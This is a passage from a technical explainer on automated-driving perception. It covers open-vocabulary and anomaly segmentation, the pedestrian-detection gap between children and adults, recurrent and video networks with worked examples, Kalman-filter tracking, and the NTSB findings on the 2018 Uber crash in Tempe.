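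SAM 3 remains a common base for new work. Meta's *SAM 3.1* mainly speeds up the tracking of many objects at once. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) found that retraining SAM 3 for other image tasks made it worse at judging whether a concept is present. Its score fell from 0.815 to 0.740 or 0.707, depending on the method. On COCO, a standard test with 80 everyday classes, SAM 3 has an AP of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 50.0 for the largest version of the newer *VL-DINO* (2026).

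Deniz and Koçyiğit tested SAM 3 on 150 nuScenes driving scenes without further training. With 13 prompts, it outlined and correctly named 84 per cent of the objects within range. The prompt "person" also picked out people on billboards, so they changed it to "pedestrian". When they used lidar to turn the outlines into boxes with real positions, the system reached an mAP of 0.298, while CenterPoint, a lidar detector trained on hand-labelled boxes, reached 0.596. Replacing the system's boxes with CenterPoint's where the two matched raised its score to 0.413, so imprecise boxes caused much of the gap. Wrong names and unreliable confidence scores account for some of the rest.

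Free text makes the list easier to change, but someone still has to write it, and each extra prompt takes time. With 13 prompts, one data-centre processor needed about an hour to process 50 minutes of driving, sampled at only two moments per second. A car can't search for every noun, and a list written in advance is unlikely to include "mattress". *VL-SAM-V3* (2026) uses a second model to suggest names from the picture. In this mode it reached an AP of 44.8 out of 100 on LVIS, a test with over a thousand categories, many of them rare.

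### Unexpected obstacles on the road

Another approach is to mark anything unfamiliar without naming it. The RoadAnomaly benchmark tests this on 60 pictures of objects outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a set of labelled street scenes. A method scores every pixel for how unfamiliar it is and flags those above a threshold. One measure is how many ordinary pixels it flags when the threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the pixels on the unfamiliar objects.

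*Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists eight methods. The best, OodDINO, had an average precision (AP) of 95.21 per cent and wrongly flagged 2.11 per cent of ordinary pixels. The paper's own method, which needs no extra training, had an AP of 50.02 per cent and wrongly flagged 61.55 per cent. Even OodDINO would wrongly flag about 21,000 pixels in a picture with a million ordinary ones. Counting pixels also gives a large object nearby far more weight than a small one far ahead, and a test of 60 pictures is too small to show how often a method would miss an obstacle in traffic.

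Results depend on where the objects are. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that uses the position of the road. Its largest gain over a similar earlier method was on a test of small hazards on the road surface. The method in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) considers only the road surface, and it did worse on RoadAnomaly, where some objects are on pavements or among plants. Ignoring the roadside reduces false alarms, but it also means missing an animal on the verge that can be in the lane a second later.

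### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Every driving dataset includes pedestrians as a class, but detectors don't find all of them equally well. Li and colleagues tested four general detectors and four designed for pedestrians on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Annotators labelled age and gender by appearance, and the skin-tone labels came with one of the datasets. The researchers included only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely obscured, and counted a person as found if a detection overlapped the annotated box with an IoU above 0.5.

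In the revised version of the study, the detectors missed an average of 43.89 per cent of 591 children and 23.75 per cent of 19,524 adults. The gap was 20.14 percentage points, compared with 1.19 between women and men. A more accurate detector can still miss a much higher share of children than adults. In the first version's figures, Faster R-CNN missed 6.92 per cent of adults but 28.26 per cent of children. The problem also predates neural detectors. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites an earlier study by Brandao that found a higher miss rate for children with older methods.

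Size probably explains much of this. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tended to have smaller boxes. A proper test would compare children and adults whose boxes are equally tall, much as *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) does for pedestrians in different poses. But even if size explained the whole gap, the danger to children would be the same. A 1.1-metre child looks as tall at 25 metres as a 1.76-metre adult does at 40, so a detector that needs a certain number of pixels finds the child later, when the car has less room to stop.

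The finding on skin tone changed between versions. In the first version, the detectors missed 38.58 per cent of pedestrians with dark skin and 31.05 per cent of those with light skin, a gap of 7.52 points. Nearly all of the gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, with gaps of about 31 and 28 points. The other six had an average gap of 0.2 points. In the revision, which used 789 dark-skinned and 2,724 light-skinned pedestrians, the average gap is 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant. The first result had already spread by then. The OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), an entry in its collection of AI incidents, draws on news reports from August 2023 with headlines about children and dark-skinned people.

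The small average gap doesn't rule out a large gap in a particular detector. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) had already found that detection was worse for people with darker skin in one of the same datasets, and neither the time of day nor people being partly hidden explained the difference.

Detection was worse at night for both adults and children. In the first version, the average miss rate rose from 21.70 per cent by day to 41.86 per cent at night for adults, and from 43.75 to 68.49 per cent for children. In the revision, the gap between children and adults is 22.45 percentage points by day and 25.48 at night. The increase in the gap is uncertain because the night pictures contain only about 70 labelled children.

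Li and colleagues tested publicly available detectors on single camera images, so these figures are not the miss rates of cars on the road. Many automated vehicles also use lidar or radar and combine detections over time. The miss rates also depend on the confidence threshold. Li and colleagues couldn't compare false alarms between groups because the annotators had labelled only some of the people in each picture.

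### Driving models without a detector

Some newer driving systems, called end-to-end models, take in camera images and output the path the car should follow, without producing a list of objects. They are usually trained on recorded human driving. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detection still helps such models if it is used only during training.

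One method uses object detection to make a map of each training scene, showing the detected objects, the planned route and the path the car took. A small network compresses the map into 32 numbers. Training then pushes the driving model to represent two scenes similarly when their maps are similar, even if the streets look different. A second method uses segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, to suppress internal features that respond mainly to sky, plants and buildings. The finished driving model runs without the detector or the segmentation network.

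They tested six driving models on NAVSIM-v2, which starts some scenes with the car off its normal path and scores the planned driving for collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort. The detection method raised the scores of both transformer models, DrivoR from 46.3 to 47.7 out of 100 and the other from 32.2 to 33.5. But it lowered the scores of all four models built on a ResNet-34 CNN, by 0.14 to 0.94 points. The transformers keep summaries of the scene separate from the features of individual patches. The CNN models have no such summaries, so the detection method changed the same features that the driving part uses.

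Segmentation helped all six models, by 0.31 to 1.01 points. DrivoR gained 0.4 points, less than the typical variation of 1.0 between training runs, so the agreement across six models is better evidence than any single result. Combining segmentation and detection on DrivoR gave a smaller gain than detection alone. Blanking out background patches at the input cut DrivoR's score to 42.9, probably because the early layers use the whole picture for context.

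Explicit detection can still improve a camera-to-path model, but the gains are small and depend on the design. The experiment doesn't compare these models with a car that runs a detector while driving. Such a car keeps a list of detected objects, so after a near miss with a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian was on the list. If a model outputs only a planned path, it is harder to tell whether it failed to detect the pedestrian or responded badly.

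## Recurrent networks and video

A detector that processes each camera frame separately has no information about motion. A car ahead looks the same in a photograph whether it is pulling away or reversing towards the camera. *DeepRacing* (Weiss and Behl, 2020) gives an example from a Formula One video game in which two frames look almost alike, but the correct paths are nearly 9 metres apart within 1.4 seconds. A network given only a single frame can't output the right path in both cases.

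A detector that processes each frame separately loses track of a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van. The survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) reports that frame-by-frame processing can also make detections jitter, which can lead to erratic driving. A recurrent neural network (RNN) addresses these problems by carrying a memory from one frame to the next. Trackers also carry information between frames, but they use an explicit list of objects, whereas an RNN learns from examples what to keep.

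### A memory carried from frame to frame

The memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state. For each frame t, a CNN summarises the picture as a list of numbers x_t. The RNN combines this with the hidden state from the frame before:

h_t = tanh(W h_(t−1) + U x_t + b)

W and U are grids of learned weights, b is a list of constants, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The hidden state starts at zero, so three frames give

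- h_1 = tanh(U x_1 + b)
- h_2 = tanh(W h_1 + U x_2 + b)
- h_3 = tanh(W h_2 + U x_3 + b)

Writing the steps out like this is called unrolling. The result is like a network with three layers that all have the same weights. Because the weights don't depend on the frame number, the RNN can process a video of any length.

Suppose the hidden state is a single number, with W = 0.9, U = 1 and b = 0, and x is 1 when a pedestrian is visible and 0 otherwise. If the pedestrian is visible in frame 1 and behind a van in frames 2 and 3, the hidden state goes from 0.762 to 0.595 to 0.490. The hidden state at frame 3 therefore still carries information about the pedestrian, even though the pedestrian isn't visible in that frame.

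### The vanishing gradient

To train an RNN, a program unrolls it and runs backpropagation from the last frame to the first. This is called backpropagation through time. Each weight's gradient is a sum over all the frames, just as a filter's gradient is a sum over all positions. For a hidden state of one number, each step back from frame t to frame t − 1 multiplies the error signal by

W × (1 − h_t²)

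In the example, this factor is 0.684 between frames 3 and 2 and 0.581 between frames 2 and 1, so only 40 per cent of the signal gets back to frame 1. Even with a factor of 0.9 per step, only 0.5 per cent (0.9^50) is left after 50 steps, which is two seconds of video at 25 frames per second. This shrinking, called the vanishing gradient, makes it very hard for the network to learn that something it saw two seconds ago matters now. A factor above 1 has the opposite effect. At 1.1 per step, the signal grows 117-fold over 50 steps and the updates become far too large.

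### LSTM and GRU

The long short-term memory (LSTM) reduces this problem with a second memory, the cell c_t. Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description*, use this version:

```
i_t = σ(W_xi x_t + W_hi h_(t−1) + b_i)        input gate
f_t = σ(W_xf x_t + W_hf h_(t−1) + b_f)        forget gate
o_t = σ(W_xo x_t + W_ho h_(t−1) + b_o)        output gate
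g_t = tanh(W_xc x_t + W_hc h_(t−1) + b_c)     new content
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)
```

The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state stays, the input gate sets how much new content enters, and the output gate sets how much of the cell state goes into the hidden state.

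Each step back along the cell multiplies the error signal by the forget gate. If the gate is 0.99, about 60 per cent of the signal is left after 50 steps (0.99^50). The memory still fades, with less than 1 per cent left after 500 steps. But the gates depend on the current frame and the previous state, so the network can learn to hold some memories for longer than others.

Donahue and colleagues compared an LSTM with a plain RNN at picking the photograph that matched a caption out of 1,000. The LSTM ranked the right photograph first for 25.0 per cent of captions, and the plain RNN did so for 21.3 per cent.

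The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014, is a simpler variant without a separate cell. A single update gate z_t replaces the input and forget gates:

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t−1) + z_t ⊙ n_t

Here n_t is the new content, and a second gate controls how much of the old state goes into it. A GRU has three sets of weights instead of the LSTM's four, so it has about a quarter fewer weights than an LSTM of the same size.

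### A CNN followed by an LSTM

The long-term recurrent convolutional network of Donahue and colleagues puts an LSTM on top of a CNN much like AlexNet. The CNN turns each frame into a list of numbers, the LSTM updates its memory with them, and a softmax layer gives a probability for each activity at every frame. The network's answer is the activity with the highest average probability over all frames.

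The researchers tested the recurrent network on UCF101, a set of over 12,000 short videos of 101 activities. They used both colour frames and optical flow, which records how far and in which direction each pixel moved between two frames. If a bright bar moves one pixel to the right, its flow is 1 horizontally and 0 vertically. They compared the network with a CNN that classified each frame separately and averaged the results.

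| Input | Single frames (%) | With LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour frames | 67.4 | 68.2 |
| Optical flow | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Both, with more weight on flow | 78.9 | 82.3 |

With colour frames, the LSTM raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. Replacing colour with flow added 7.0 points without any recurrence, so measuring motion directly helped much more than adding memory. The LSTM's effect on individual activities was often much larger than the average. On one part of the test, accuracy rose by 41 points for hitting a punching bag and fell by 16 for hitting a speed bag. The two activities look similar, so some of the gain may be a shift from one answer to the other. The network also processed only 16 frames at a time, or about half a second of video, which hardly tests long memory.

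### Convolution inside the memory

An ordinary LSTM stores its memory as a list, which has no built-in layout for where things are in the picture. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Convolutional LSTM Network*, made the memory a grid and replaced the matrix multiplications with convolutions. The new content, for example, becomes

G_t = tanh(W_xc ∗ X_t + W_hc ∗ H_(t−1) + b_c)

where ∗ is convolution and the capital letters stand for stacks of feature maps. With 5 × 5 filters on the hidden state, information can move up to two grid cells per frame, so wider filters can follow faster objects. With 1 × 1 filters it can't move at all.

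In one test, networks were given ten frames of a video of two bouncing handwritten digits and had to predict the next ten. A two-layer convolutional LSTM with 10 million parameters had a loss of 3,734, compared with 4,832 for an ordinary LSTM with 143 million. When Shi and colleagues changed the state filters to 1 × 1 and widened the input filters instead, the loss rose to 4,783.

Shi and colleagues' real application was forecasting rain. Their network took five radar maps of Hong Kong, recorded six minutes apart, and predicted the next 15 maps, covering 90 minutes. The score was the intersection over union of the predicted and actual areas of rain. The convolutional LSTM scored 0.577, the Hong Kong Observatory's optical-flow method 0.522 and an ordinary LSTM 0.286. Training and test sequences could come from the same day, which may have helped the learned methods. Shi and colleagues did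 not test a network that gets only the latest map, so their results don't measure how much the earlier maps helped.

### How far a single frame gets

In *Large-scale Video Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Karpathy, Toderici and colleagues (2014) tested how much motion helps a CNN recognise sports, using a million YouTube videos of 487 sports. A CNN that processed single frames named the sport correctly for 59.3 per cent of the videos, and the best CNN that processed ten frames together did so for 60.9 per cent. They found that motion helped with juggling clubs and climbing poles, but the network that used motion was more likely to do worse when the camera was moving, as a car's camera usually is.

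*Beyond Short Snippets* (2015) reports 73.1 per cent on the same collection, with networks that used pooling or an LSTM to cover longer stretches of video. The result doesn't prove that the networks used motion, because a longer stretch is also more likely to include a single frame that reveals the answer.

Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, compared designs on Kinetics, a set of about 240,000 training clips showing 400 human actions. Averaging a CNN's predictions for 25 frames gave 62.2 per cent accuracy, and adding an LSTM to the same type of CNN gave 63.3. Both CNNs had started with filters learned from ImageNet. When they were trained from scratch instead, adding the LSTM lowered accuracy from 57.9 to 53.9 per cent. Averaging ignores the order of the frames, so it can't tell opening a door from closing it, but this evidently makes little difference to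 accuracy on Kinetics.

One reason is that the scenery often reveals the action. In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019) froze a network trained to recognise places and trained one layer on top of it to name the activities in UCF101. It was right 59.7 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. The people were still in the pictures, so the features may describe more than scenery. Choi and colleagues then trained a network with two extra penalties, one for features that reveal the type of scene and one for confident guesses when the people are masked out. This improved its results when they adapted it to other video tasks.

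In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) tested models on videos that show a person doing one thing against a background that suggests another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. Each model chose from five answers, including the person's action and the action that fits the background.

| Model | Chose the person's action (%) | Chose the background's action (%) |
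|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only, a video CNN | 35.8 | 55.4 |
| CLIP, middle frame only | 29.3 | 53.7 |
| SigLIP2, middle frame only | 25.5 | 58.9 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion weights | 40.3 | 48.8 |
| InternVL3, 78 billion weights | 45.7 | 48.4 |

*Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) tested models on videos of computer-generated people performing the same movements in three settings. The models were more likely to give answers such as "golf" when the setting was an autumn park. Giving more frames to InternVL3, a language model that also takes video, reduced the errors caused by the background, but making the model larger hardly reduced them.

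Removing the background from training videos makes a network rely less on scenery, but also makes it less accurate on ordinary videos. Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only on people cut out of their surroundings, then tested it on videos where the background suggested a different action from the one being performed. It chose the background's action in 2.1 per cent of these videos, down from 23.4 per cent, with 50 possible answers. But its accuracy on ordinary videos fell from 49.9 to 23.5 per cent. The background is useful evidence most of the time, but it misleads when somebody does something unusual for the place, such as kneeling in a traffic lane.

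### Two streams, 3D filters and attention over time

*Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a network that handles time without a recurrent memory. It uses one CNN for a single colour frame and another for the optical flow between ten successive pairs of frames, then combines their softmax values. On UCF101, the colour CNN scored 73.0 per cent, the flow CNN 83.7 and the two together 88.0.

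They also trained a CNN on 11 stacked colour frames, which contain the same motion in raw form. It reached only 56.4 per cent, against 81.0 for a flow CNN on the same part of the test, so motion was hard to learn from raw pixels with a dataset of this size. However, computing flow took 0.06 seconds per pair of frames on their hardware, which is too slow to keep up with a camera that delivers a new frame every 0.04 seconds (25 frames per second).

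A 3D convolution slides its filters through time as well as across the picture. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, recommend filters of 3 × 3 × 3, which cover three frames. A filter with weights of −1 for the first frame, 0 for the second and 1 for the third gives a positive value where the picture gets brighter and zero where nothing changes.

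Filters that span time as well as space have more weights to learn, so Carreira and Zisserman started from flat filters trained on ImageNet. They copied each filter along the time axis and divided the weights by the number of copies, so that a video of an unchanging picture gives the same response as the picture. Their network scored 71.1 per cent on Kinetics from colour frames alone, 7.8 points more than the LSTM, and 74.2 per cent with optical flow added. They trained it on 64 frames at a time, or about two and a half seconds of video.

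Video transformers extend attention to patches in other frames. Eight frames of 196 patches make 1,568 patches, and the computation needed to compare each with all the others grows quickly. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) splits the comparisons into two steps. The model first compares each patch with those at the same position in other frames, then with those in its own frame. This takes 206 comparisons per patch instead of 1,569. The version that compared every patch with all the others ran out of memory at 32 frames.

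Their experiments also show that motion matters more on some datasets than on others. Removing attention over time lowered accuracy from 78.0 to 76.9 per cent on Kinetics, but from 59.5 to 36.6 per cent on Something-Something, whose clips show people handling objects and where the label often depends on the direction of movement. Video networks can learn to use motion, but a high score on Kinetics is weak evidence that they do.

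### Recurrence in newer models

Recurrence has returned in state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known. *VideoSEMA* (2026) gives Mamba's update as

h_t = A_t ⊙ h_(t−1) + B_t (Δ_t ⊙ x_t)

y_t = C_t h_t + D ⊙ x_t

A_t does the job of the LSTM's forget gate, and y_t is the output. Because the old state no longer passes through a tanh, a program can compute many time steps in parallel during training. *VideoMamba* (2024) explains that the computation grows in proportion to the length of the video, while that of full attention grows with the square of the length.

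Several designs combine recurrence over time with attention inside each frame. *TRecViT* (2024) alternates the two and needs far less memory and computation than an ordinary video transformer. *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025) describes a network that learns without labels by reconstructing a mostly hidden frame that comes up to ten seconds later in the video. In driving, *MambaFusion* (2026) uses a state-space model to combine sensor data over time for 3D object detection.

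The simpler update struggles to track identical objects through many swaps. In a shell game, a ball is under one of three identical cups, the cups change places repeatedly, and the model has to say where the ball is. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers, on this game. Its recurrent layers can keep or fade what they store, but they can't exchange the contents of two places, which every swap requires. The trained model was always right with 5 swaps but scored 38 per cent with 50, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

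Ye and colleagues then changed the attention layers so that each reads its own earlier outputs. This lets a result pass from one moment to the next within the same layer, instead of having to move up a layer each time. After training on games of up to 30 swaps, the new model scored 99 per cent with 50 swaps and 84 per cent with 100. Among general models that reason in text before answering, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40 per cent with 50 swaps and GPT-6 Sol scored 97 per cent. But GPT-6 Sol wrote about 600 tokens (pieces of words) even for a five-swap video, while the recurrent model needs only one.

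To keep the latest position, the recurrent model loses details from earlier moments. The game is also much simpler than a street, because one of the cups always hides a ball, and in training the model got the ball's correct position after every quarter of a second of video or every swap.

### Memory and delay

A car has to keep up with incoming frames on a computer with limited memory. An LSTM with 256 units carries 512 numbers from one frame to the next, however long it has been running. A video transformer that keeps past frames has to store a key and a value for every patch in every attention layer. With 196 patches per frame and 768 numbers in each key and each value, this is 301,056 numbers per frame in each layer, or about 60 million per layer for ten seconds of video at 20 frames per second.

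*KeyRec* (2026) measures this growth in a model that answers questions about videos. The table compares STOM-CTR, a method that limits how much the model stores, with keeping every frame. The delay is the time from the first frame to the first word of the answer.

| Frames | Delay, all kept (s) | Memory, all kept (GiB) | Delay, limited (s) | Memory, limited (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.7 | 17.1 | 5.9 | 15.1 |
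| 256 | 26.6 | 39.2 | 20.0 | 15.5 |
| 512 | out of memory | out of memory | 39.1 | 16.6 |

Limiting the storage keeps memory use almost constant, but the model still takes nearly 0.08 seconds to process each frame, which is about 13 frames per second. A self-driving car would need a much smaller model or faster hardware.

A recurrent state has a constant size, but it mixes all past frames together, so old ones are hard to remove. *Spool* (2026) reports that leaving expired video in the state makes answers less accurate. Its solution works because each block of video updates the state by multiplying it by one term and adding another. Suppose the state is 10, the first block multiplies by 0.9 and adds 2, and the second multiplies by 0.8 and adds 1. The state goes to 11 and then to 9.8. To remove the first block, the program applies the stored second step to 10 and gets 9, without processing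 any video again. An LSTM's update doesn't have this form, so the shortcut wouldn't work there.

*Occupancy Learning with Spatiotemporal Memory* (2025) describes how driving systems often keep a short queue of features from past frames and line them up with the current view. It proposes replacing the queue with a single memory tied to positions in the scene, which takes less space. For live video, *Visual-State Graph Memory for Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) reports that giving an ordinary model the most recent frames can rival methods designed for the task. But if a child walked behind a van ten seconds ago and the queue covers only five seconds, the system has no record of the child.

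## Tracking objects, and two sets of crashes

A tracker keeps a list of the objects around the car from one frame to the next. It determines whether a box in the new frame shows the same pedestrian as a box in the last one, and it estimates how fast each object is moving. A camera detector's boxes don't include speed, and without it the car can't predict where a pedestrian will be in two seconds.

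### Predict, match, update, drop

For every new frame, a typical tracker goes through four steps:

1. *Predict.* It moves each object on the list to where the object should be by now, given its last position and speed.
2. *Match.* It pairs the predictions with the new detections so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, and refuses pairs that are too far apart. Trackers that work on the picture often use intersection over union instead of distance.
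3. *Update.* It corrects the position and speed of each matched object.
4. *Start and drop.* A detection without a partner starts a new track. Many trackers ignore a new track until it has matched a few more detections, since it may be a false alarm. The tracker deletes any track that has gone unmatched for a set number of frames.

The prediction helps the tracker avoid confusing people with each other. Suppose two pedestrians on a crossing walk towards each other at 1.5 metres per second. Pedestrian A is 2.00 metres from the kerb and pedestrian B is at 2.20. A tenth of a second later, the detector finds people at 2.04 and 2.16. The predictions are 2.15 for A and 2.05 for B, so the tracker correctly assigns 2.16 to A and 2.04 to B. If it compared the detections with the old positions instead, it would swap the two people and calculate that both had slowed to 0.4 metres per second.

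### A Kalman update by hand

Most trackers use a Kalman filter for the update. It takes a weighted average of the prediction and the detection, with more weight on whichever is less uncertain. It measures uncertainty as variance, the average squared error.

In another example with pedestrian A, the position is 2.00 metres with a variance of 0.08, and the camera delivers ten frames per second. The variance grows by 0.02 per frame, because people speed up and slow down, and the detector's own variance is 0.30. This time the detector puts A at 2.35 metres.

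- predicted position: 2.00 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 2.15
- predicted variance: 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10
- weight on the detection (the gain): 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.25
- new position: 2.15 + 0.25 × (2.35 − 2.15) = 2.20
- new variance: (1 − 0.25) × 0.10 = 0.075

The tracker moves its estimate only a quarter of the way from the prediction to the detection because this detector is less reliable than the prediction. A full Kalman filter also treats the speed as uncertain, so a detection ahead of the prediction raises the estimated speed.

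If the detector misses A, the tracker skips the update and keeps predicting. After five missed frames, it estimates A's position as 2.75 metres, with a variance of 0.18. By the sixth frame the variance is 0.20 and the gain is 0.4, so a new detection would now have more weight in the estimate.

The limit for dropping a track is a compromise. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second needs 3.3 seconds, or 33 frames, to pass behind a van five metres long. A tracker that drops tracks after five frames loses that person. One that waits for 40 frames keeps the person's track, but it also keeps false alarms, and people who have turned back, on the list for four seconds.

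### 108 misses an hour

A camera that takes 30 frames per second takes 108,000 an hour. If a pedestrian is in view for the whole hour, a detector with 99.9 per cent recall misses them in 108 of those frames. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested on single street images did much worse, missing about 24 per cent of adults.

A single miss does little harm, because the tracker keeps predicting the pedestrian's position. Suppose it drops a track after five misses in a row. If misses were independent, the probability of missing any given five consecutive frames would be 0.001^5, or 10^−15. At 108,000 frames an hour, the tracker would lose the pedestrian about once in a million years.

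Consecutive frames are nearly identical, because a pedestrian walks only about five centimetres in a thirtieth of a second. If the detector misses someone in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge, it will probably miss them in the next frame too.

Suppose that after a miss, the detector has a 90 per cent chance of missing the next frame as well. Recall can still be 99.9 per cent, with 108 misses an hour, but the misses now come in about 11 runs averaging ten frames each. The probability that a run lasts at least five frames is 0.9^4 ≈ 0.66, so the tracker loses the pedestrian about seven times an hour.

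The 90 per cent figure is an illustration, and the true figure depends on the detector and the scene. Some misses probably last for one frame, since Azulay and Weiss found that moving a picture by a single pixel can change a network's output. Recall measured on separate images can't show whether misses are scattered or clustered. To show that, a test must use video and record how long each gap in detection lasts.

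### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A tracker can also fail when the sensors detect the object in time. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it.

The car did not depend on cameras alone. It had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and ten cameras, although the near-range cameras were not in use. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, by investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs what the system recorded:

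| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | – | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other several times | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
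| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. (The investigators' text gives the first class as "other", where their table has "vehicle".)

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. The changes of class mattered because the system stopped using the earlier positions after each one. Like the tracker at the first frame of the Kalman example, it then had a position but no speed, so it predicted that the woman would stay where she was.

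The system also failed to predict that she would cross the road when it kept the same class for a moment. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it, so once it had a little tracking history, it predicted that she would move up the left lane. The system assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

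The car had enough time to stop. Its software normally limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, and let it build up by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within these limits, stopping from 45 mph takes about 42 metres, so the car needed to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the system still predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane. By then, a tracker that kept the object's earlier positions when its class changed would have had more than two seconds of sideways movement to extrapolate.

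The crash is poor evidence about neural networks that use camera images, because the investigators' table attributes the object classes to radar or lidar. The most important error was in how the software used those classes. Extra sensors help prevent missed detections, but they can't correct a prediction rule that discards their measurements.

### Causes outside perception

The system had no provision for jaywalkers. It did not assign a goal to pedestrians who were away from a crossing, though it could extrapolate their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. A correct classification might therefore have been enough to predict the pedestrian's path, but only if it had stayed the same from frame to frame.

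The software also delayed braking on purpose. When it recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act. Uber added this delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, the car could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound a warning and begin to slow gently, as it did 0.2 seconds before impact.

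This rule treated a crash at 39 mph as no worse than one at a much lower speed. The car was about 22 metres from the woman 1.2 seconds before impact. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. Real brakes take a moment to build force, so the actual reduction would have been smaller.

 The NTSB found that ruling out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

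Uber disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the Volvo and Uber systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Uber did not fully replace the functions it had disabled.

That left the operator as the main safeguard. Video from inside the car shows her looking down towards her phone for long periods. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

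The board also named contributing factors. Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The pedestrian had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department had not overseen the testing closely enough.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. It then replayed the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. According to Uber, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. But the new version contained many changes, so the replay doesn't isolate the effect of keeping earlier positions.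 The replay is also weak evidence about other situations, because it covered only the crash that prompted the changes.

### The learned memory in openpilot

openpilot, a driver-assistance program from the US company comma.ai, carries information between frames in a learned form. It runs on a $999 device that owners attach to the windscreen and plug into the car's electronics, as described in 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article from a Chinese motor-industry publication. In some cars openpilot controls both steering and speed. In others it only steers, and the manufacturer's cruise control handles distance and braking. The driver has to watch the road throughout.

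Earlier versions of openpilot's driving model used a CNN to summarise the camera frames and a GRU to carry a hidden state of 512 numbers from one step to the next. A newer version replaces the GRU with attention over a short window. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision encoder with 352.9 million parameters that turns each pair of frames into 32 lists of 512 numbers. A temporal transformer with 16.2 million parameters combines eight such pairs, taken 0.2 seconds apart, and plans the car's path. The model's other outputs include an estimate of the vehicle ahead.

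The oldest pair in the window is only 1.4 seconds older than the newest, so the model has no record of a pedestrian who has been behind a van for two seconds. A tracker could still have the pedestrian on its list if it waited long enough before dropping tracks. But the learned memory doesn't depend on a class label staying the same, so it can't fail in quite the way Uber's tracker did.

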